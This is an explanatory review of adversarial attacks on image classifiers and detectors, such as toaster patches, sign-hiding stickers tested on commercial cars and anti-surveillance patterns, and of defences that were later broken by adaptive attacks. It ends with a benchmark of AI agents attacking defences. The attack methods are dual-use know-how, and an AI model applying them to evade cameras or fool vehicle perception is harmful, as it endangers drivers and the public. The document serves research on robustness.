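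Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: InceptionV3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed one patch against all five together and averaged its success over the same five. They computed another against a single network and tested it on that network. For the black-box test, they computed a patch against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

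For every patch size, they pasted each patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images. Larger patches succeeded more often. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch covering 1% is a square about 22 pixels wide, and one covering 10% is about 71 pixels wide. All the computed patches did far better than the picture of a toaster at the same size. This control shows that the network responds to something in the patch that a real toaster lacks, and that covering part of the photograph is not enough to fool it.

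The toaster patch has to produce one chosen label on any image, at any location, so it needed to be much larger than attacks with easier goals to succeed reliably. Brown and colleagues mention earlier work in which changing a single pixel, 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, changed the label of most images. In that work, the attacker knew the network's weights, computed a separate change for each image and accepted any wrong label.

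Brown and colleagues also disguised the patch as a tie-dye peace sign, adding a term to the training objective to keep its colours close to a tie-dye pattern. The disguised patch kept much of its effect. They argue that an attacker may not need to hide a patch, since many systems run without anyone checking each image, and a passer-by might mistake the sticker for art.

A patch printed on an ordinary colour printer changed VGG16's classification of a photographed banana from banana at 97% to toaster at 99%. This is a white-box result, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch. Brown and colleagues tested a printed patch on only one third-party product, the image recognition app Demitasse. It was much less successful there than on the known networks, and worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. Unlike Sharif and colleagues, they had not adjusted the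 colours for printing, which may be part of the reason. They also advise anyone who prints the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

### Smaller patches and the salience explanation

An attacker who knows the image and where the patch will go can use a smaller patch. LaVAN, a method that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg published in 2018, fooled Inception v3 with visible noise that covered about 2% of the image and did not touch the main object. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 2% is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels. Some of this noise also worked on other images and in other positions.

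LaVAN fits Brown and colleagues' view that a patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object, so the network can misclassify an image even when the main object is in full view. This explanation is plausible, but Brown and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by attacking a network trained to name everything in the picture.

"Adversarial Patch" (2017) predicts that an object detector, which looks for several things in one image, will label a toaster patch as a toaster, and that the patch will not affect how the detector labels other objects. This prediction applies to patches computed to look like a toaster, but an attacker can also compute a patch for a different purpose, such as stopping the detector from finding the object that carries it.

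### Patches against object detectors

A detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. Driving systems and surveillance cameras generally need detectors because they have to find a person or a sign in a wide scene. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. One likely reason is that a detector scores many overlapping boxes around the same object, and a hiding attack must push all of them below the threshold.

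Recent papers report that printed patches work under particular conditions. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches as they went about normal activities, and the patches hid them from detectors most effectively at 1 to 1.5 metres. Many surveillance cameras film people from much further away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success for printed patches in real scenes. But *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) finds that patches computed on low-resolution images, the usual practice, tend to do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

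Printed patterns can also fool cameras that follow a target. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a computed pattern that draws a tracking drone towards the person holding it, close enough to capture the drone or make it crash. The tests included commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. These drones use trackers, which estimate the position of one chosen target from frame to frame, so the result is little evidence of how a classifier would label an image.

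*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) used the network ArcFace to compute a printed patch that also fooled FaceNet, a network the attacker had not used. The paper leaves open whether the patch would work on commercial systems. A person watching would probably notice the patch, according to the paper.

### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

Most of these experiments use models that anyone can download. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. The cars read road signs through a camera behind the windscreen and show them to the driver. Published work treats such systems as detectors.

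Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had transferred between models in the physical world. One, RP2, is a 2018 version of the stop-sign attack adapted for detectors. The others, SIB and FTE, date from 2019 and 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions came close to or exceeded the published success rates on the original models. The team then computed stickers against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Each car drove past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

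Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, giving five combinations of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each combination with three attacks and two public detectors, for a total of 30 set-ups, and ran each set-up three times.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Set-ups that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
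| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful set-ups worked in all three runs. Both involved the same car and the stop sign, and neither attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. They could not have taken them from a map, because the signs stood on the roof only for the test. FTE failed in every set-up, although its original paper had reported success on a commercial car.

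Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. In three of the four cars, the system stored a sign after detecting it for one second. When they hid the sign for 60 seconds and then drove on, the car still responded to it at the place where it had stood. An appearing attack therefore needs to succeed only once, but a hiding attack must succeed throughout the approach, since a single lapse lets the car register the sign.

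Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each long enough for the system to memorise a sign, and the attack works in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. The chances of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

If an approach is divided into five stretches and each attack has a 50% chance of working in each stretch, the hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3% of the time, while the appearing attack, which must work in at least one, succeeds 97% of the time. Averaging over distances would give 50% for both. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each stretch succeeds on only 59% of approaches.

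Wang and colleagues applied this correction to white-box attacks on public detectors, measured outdoors with printed signs. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. The appearing version of SIB reached 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% when transferred to other detectors. The corrected figures are estimates, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If a patch that works at 10 metres usually also works at 15, the true rate for hiding attacks would be higher.

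Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. One of the four cars no longer had a stop sign in memory after 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. The car that the two attacks did fool had a long memory. Wang and colleagues had no access to the software and could not explain why this car was so much easier to fool. The stop sign did not appear on its display in any run, so the attacks succeeded more often than the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

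### A shirt and a car against surveillance cameras

In 2026, two demonstrations aimed at surveillance cameras attracted press attention. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching the artist Simon Weckert demonstrate a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes. Weckert's camera ran YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, which drew a box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box disappeared when Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

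Weckert had computed the pattern against YOLO, so this was a test on a known model. He designed it in response to police cameras at a Berlin subway stop, but he doesn't know what software they run, so he can't say whether the shirt works on them. He expects to need a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. Koebler doesn't describe a trial with an ordinary shirt held up in the same way, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering the body.

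The other demonstration targeted Flock cameras, which stand at roadsides in many US towns, read licence plates and record a vehicle's make, model and colour. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media drove a Toyota Yaris past one of these cameras. The car was wrapped in a computed pattern meant to stop the camera's software from detecting a vehicle at all, though the car would still appear in the footage.

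After the test, Swearingen said it had proved that the pattern worked. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said he had run about 31 million tests over the past year and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. These are his own figures, and none of the detectors is the Flock product. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) cautioned that the Toyota result came from a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

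According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the video showed a narrower success. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows. Swearingen says the camera saves no picture when its confidence is below 75%, but Carscoops doesn't report a confidence score for the fully wrapped car or the number of passes.

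In the demonstration, one camera failed at least once to detect one car with its windows covered. This does not show that the pattern was responsible, because Carscoops mentions no comparison with plain vinyl over the same surfaces. Windows are an obvious cue for recognising a car, so covering them in any colour might have lowered the camera's confidence. The method is also of little practical use, since the driver cannot see out of the covered windows and people can easily spot the car.

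### The dispute over the danger in practice

Sceptics have good evidence that laboratory success rates overstate the danger. In the commercial car tests, attacks that had transferred about half the time between research models failed in 28 of 30 set-ups. A deployed system may combine many frames and retain earlier detections. According to Carscoops, Flock cameras also respond to details such as wheels and heat. Some of the most successful laboratory attacks were made at short distances or against models whose weights the attacker had, and a person would notice most of the patches.

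*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues also found two attacks that worked every time in their tests. Their average of 6.67% over four cars describes the risk to a random car, but an attacker can look for a vulnerable one. Someone who buys or rents the same model as the target can try many stickers in private and use only those that work. Wang and colleagues used published attacks from 2018 to 2022 and didn't tune them to the cars, so their average probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

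Nearly all the attacks that failed on cars were hiding attacks, which a system with a long memory resists well. The same memory helps appearing attacks, which make a car register a false sign, but Wang and colleagues did not test these on the four cars. Manufacturers that want assurance against stickers nobody has tried yet would need a defence with a provable guarantee, such as the certificates that researchers have developed for traffic-sign classifiers.

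On present evidence, an attacker who knows the model can often fool it with a printed pattern, but attacks on an unknown product rarely succeed, and it is hard to predict when they will. Access to the product itself helps an attacker most. Wang and colleagues needed about two hours per car to test 12 altered signs and two normal ones, three times each.

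## 2015 to 2026: defences against small perturbations

A defence against small perturbations fails if any change within the allowed size makes the classifier give the wrong label, so an attacker needs to find only one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Many failed because they disrupted the gradient that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples.

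### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

In 2015 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains two networks one after the other. The first learns from ordinary labels but divides its scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before softmax, which makes its probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce those softer probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the engineer sets $T$ back to 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that the method cut an attack's success rate on one network from about 95% to below 0.5%.

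The temperature explains most of this improvement. With $T = 100$, the second network has to produce scores that lie far apart, because the division shrinks every difference by a factor of 100. If there are two classes and one leads by 2 after the division, it gets a probability of 88%. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the remaining 12%, which is large enough for an attack to use. Without the division, the lead is 200 and the remaining probability is about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the fast gradient sign method does not change the picture.

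However, the decision boundary has not moved. An attacker who divides all the scores by 100 keeps their order, and therefore the label, but gets a usable gradient back. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recall in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this step is enough to break distillation.

Some defences spoil the gradient that standard attacks follow, an effect researchers call gradient masking. These attacks then find no useful direction, which can make the network seem robust when it isn't. An attacker who knows how the defence works can replace the part that spoils the gradient with something smoother, or estimate the gradient by comparing the network's outputs on many nearby pictures. They can also compute the attack on a similar network without the defence and rely on it to fool the defended one too.

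### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits that the original papers set.

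Some of the defences contained a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the label, but computed the gradient as if each jump from 0 to 1 were a ramp, a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

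It is even simpler against a defence that cleans up the picture before classification. If the clean-up step $g$ returns nearly the same picture that it received, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step then goes in a slightly wrong direction, but over many steps the attack still reaches an adversarial example.

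Other defences used randomness. One resized each picture by a random amount and padded it with a random border, so the gradient differed on every run. Its designers had said it was computationally impossible to attack a larger set of random patterns. Athalye and colleagues did so with expectation over transformation, the averaging method first used for printed objects, and reduced accuracy to zero.

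PixelDefend posed a different problem for attackers. It uses a generative model to change the picture, step by step, into a similar but more probable one. Together, these steps amount to an extremely deep network, and the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. BPDA avoids this problem because the attacker never computes the gradient through those steps.

The table lists the defences for which Athalye and colleagues give figures before and after their attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are for a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

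| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Removing and rebuilding parts of the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In the second row, adding the encoding made adversarial training less effective. Adversarial training alone kept 47% of the images correct at this budget. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

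The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the reported accuracy of either, although for one it was already only 16%, at half the perturbation budget used for the other.

They also describe five results that suggest gradient masking:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than one with many steps.
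- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these could happen if the gradient attack were working properly. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. However, passing all five checks does not prove that the attack works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, and that some defences with masked gradients do not show these signs.

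### Thirteen defences and the rule of adaptive testing

Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defence being tested, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and defeated all of them. Nearly all of these papers had reported adaptive attacks, but they had often reused attacks that broke earlier defences without changing them.

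| Defence | Original result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% accuracy | under 0.5% accuracy |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

All four results are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255. K-Winners Take All masks gradients on purpose. In every layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image switches many units on or off. The loss therefore jumps irregularly, and the gradient at any point shows only how the loss changes before the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and averaged the results. The average showed the overall slope of the loss, and 100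 steps along it were enough to defeat the defence.

The original paper on the defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, on pixels between 0 and 1. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier for ten balanced classes should do better than about 10%. The reported accuracy was too high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials, which cancelled out mathematically, made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant steps, and most of the claimed robustness disappeared.

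"The Odds are Odd" tries to detect attacks instead of resisting them. Its method adds noise to a picture and checks whether the class scores shift in an unusual way. PGD pictures stand out because the network is too confident about them, and pictures with the smallest possible change stand out because they lie too close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, which left little for a detector that uses only the scores to find. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks.

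Breaking the thirteen defences needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers have drawn from both studies the rule that a defence counts as tested only after someone has seriously tried to break that particular defence. Athalye and colleagues add that limiting the attacker's computing time makes no sense, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

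### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing attacks by hand takes skill and time, and the results are hard to compare. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them aimed at particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares of the picture and keeps any change that helps. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the gradient is masked. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one.

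RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only defences that AutoAttack can measure reasonably well, which excludes those that are random, have zero gradients or run an optimisation for each picture. Outside researchers can get a listed model's score lowered by finding a stronger attack on it. The leaderboard needs these restrictions because AutoAttack is a good minimum test for an ordinary network, but for an unusual defence it is the kind of ready-made attack that Tramèr and colleagues warned against.

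### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training has held up best. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues gave it its usual form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem: find the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the engineer's: choose weights $\theta$ that keep even this worst loss small on average. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for the worst case. Training then repeats these steps:

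1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD against the current weights, for example with ten steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The network changes after every batch, so the old attacks become outdated and step 2 must be repeated. This takes a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training step with a ten-step attack needs nine times as much as an ordinary one.

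It also lowers clean accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network that Athalye and colleagues trained reached 95%, while the robust network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.14% of unaltered images correctly. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described offer an explanation, since adversarial training teaches the network to do without them. Many later methods use a loss named TRADES, which makes the trade-off adjustable:

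$$J(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} KL\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second penalises differences between the network's probabilities before and after the attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

Athalye and colleagues point out that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited robustness when the attacker's changes are restricted in a different way.

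### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

The field's standard problem has become classifying CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Athalye and colleagues found that the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and AutoAttack later reduced this to 44.04%.

Later gains came mostly from more data and larger networks. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added half a million images that a classifier had labelled. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The same year, Peng and colleagues slightly improved the network's architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues set a record in 2024 with a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic.

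| Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so extra data has restored much of the clean accuracy first lost to adversarial training. MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the internal features of an already trained robust network. This may also flatten the gradient, so the gain deserves more caution than earlier ones.

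Six years of work thus gained about 30 points on 32-by-32-pixel images. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe small perturbations as a toy problem on which progress has still been slow, and they partly blame weak evaluations.

### The limits of scale and the comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would finish the job. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, the main formula is

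$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The constant $E$ doesn't, so it marks the loss that no amount of scale removes. With poorer synthetic images both $B$ and $E$ are larger.

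According to the fit, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack and beat the older network, which had 267 million weights.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% at much larger scales. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. That would take 25,000 of the most powerful chips of the time around 3,000 years. Their largest training runs used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates the fitted curve by almost nine powers of ten. The exact ceiling is a guess, but the conclusion that scaling alone is impractical would hold even if the estimate were far off.

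To find out what the predicted ceiling meant, the team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked ones. If people also correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the ceiling.

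Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and of GPT-4 to class 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning that they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the others, no object was clearly visible. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

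This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 can never alter what a picture shows. It sometimes does when the picture is tiny and the attacker has to change visible shapes to fool the network. The comparison is still biased in people's favour, because the attack targeted the network and nobody can compute a gradient through a human eye. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this in part when they say that their figures do not show how people would do under attack. Three colleagues are also a small sample. The study is good evidence that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but weaker evidence that 90% is the right one.

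### Purification by diffusion models

Adversarial training must be repeated for every new network, whereas purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the picture first, as PixelDefend did. Later purification methods used diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues add enough noise to the incoming picture to obscure the attacker's pattern, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. The classifier labels the result. They reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than any adversarially trained network had reached at the time.

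This defence has two features that had misled earlier evaluators. It is random, and it passes the picture through a large network many times, so the full gradient takes a great deal of computation. Nie and colleagues had attacked it with AutoAttack and an approximate gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used PGD with better gradients, averaged over many random purifications. For one of the networks, robust accuracy fell from about 71% to about 47%. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) also cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

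Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) argue in *DiffBreak* that earlier tests computed the gradient incorrectly and purified each attacked picture only once. Because purification is random, an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly until it fools the classifier. If a picture succeeds in 20% of purifications, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same weakness in a randomised classifier that mislabelled even unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time. The weakness matters most where attempts are unlimited. A face scanner that locks after three failures would be harder to exploit this way.

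Diffusion purification has kept more of its accuracy than PixelDefend did, but its first reported figure was much too high, and each careful re-evaluation has lowered it.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid the usual drawbacks. It needed no adversarial training, ran about as fast as an ordinary network and kept a clean accuracy of around 90% on CIFAR-10. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they added adversarial training, their results were the best published.

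One defence shrinks the picture to several resolutions, adds noise to each version and enlarges them all again. The network processes the versions together, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each produce a set of class scores. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. For each class, it returns the third-highest value across the layers. This prevents a single layer from deciding the label on its own when an attack has made it extremely confident.

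Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when an attack started from a blank image and aimed at "cat", it produced something with the features of a cat. Adversarially trained networks behave the same way, so the result suggested that the gradient gave the attack useful information and that the network relied on features people can see.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already given reason to doubt the ensemble defence by showing that attacks could defeat combinations of weak defences about as easily as the individual defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began with two tests for gradient masking. They plotted the loss around a picture and found it full of spikes, which mostly came from the noise. They also modified the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example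 nearby, and ran the original attack on it. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

They then trained the defence with the published code, without adversarial training, and built their own attack in stages.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
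| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average in a copy of the defence, computed adversarial images on that copy and used them against the real defence. If CrossMax had made the defence robust, these images should have failed. The rest of the drop came from averaging out the noise and continuing the attack for longer. The figures come from 100 test images, so they are uncertain by several points, but a drop of 50 points is far outside that margin.

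The evaluation in the first version of the report also had an error. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the output of the previous stage, so the total change grew to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program.

The cat-like patterns were real, but they did not imply robustness. Robust networks tend to have gradients that people can interpret, but a network that is easy to fool can have them too. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, had earlier shown interpretable gradients without being robust.

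### Adversarially trained CLIP encoders

An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network sorts images into ten fixed classes. Researchers want CLIP's image encoder to be robust for any class name a user might write, including names not used in the robust training.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed a method called TeCoA. It leaves the text encoder as it is and continues to train the image encoder on ImageNet. PGD changes each photograph so that its embedding moves away from the embedding of the correct class name, and training pulls it back:

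$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $p_y$ is CLIP's own softmax over cosine similarities. At a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in training, so some of the robustness carries over to new classes. Clean accuracy on those 15 datasets falls because the encoder adapts to ImageNet's 1,000 class names and loses some of what it had learned from 400 million captions.

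FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels or class names. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder $\phi_0$ and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original gave the unaltered one:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

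Because FARE's embeddings stay close to those of the original CLIP encoder, it loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA on datasets outside ImageNet. An engineer can also put the new encoder into a system built around CLIP without retraining the rest of the system.

Later work changes either the amount of training or the attack used during training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP from the start on adversarial images with web captions, and reports robust accuracy on ImageNet about 20 points above earlier robust versions. This gives up the main advantage of TeCoA and FARE, which need only a short extra round of training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* computes attacks against several descriptions of the class at once, because attacks computed against the single template "A photo of a {label}" may fail against richer descriptions.

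These encoders are ordinary networks whose gradients an attacker can use, so their results are less likely to be overturned by stronger attacks than those of the random defences above. But TeCoA's main result is for perturbations of up to 1/255, and FARE's encoders were trained at 2/255 and 4/255, all well below the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10.

### AI agents that attack defences

AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent can break published defences, which might be possible if the task mostly requires applying known techniques carefully. The agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defence mislabels. An attack counts as a break if it lowers the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

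Carlini and colleagues started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a research archive over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, which implements similar ideas in short, tidy code.

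General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps of a human attacker. It first gets the defended classifier to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step and finally extends this to a full PGD attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first round of tests, got this far with the 51 real defences:

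| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 13 |
| Full PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures thus occurred before gradients mattered. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures were mistakes that human researchers also make. In one case the model replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which ran without errors but gave the attack no useful direction. The models never found the right remedy when a gradient was masked.

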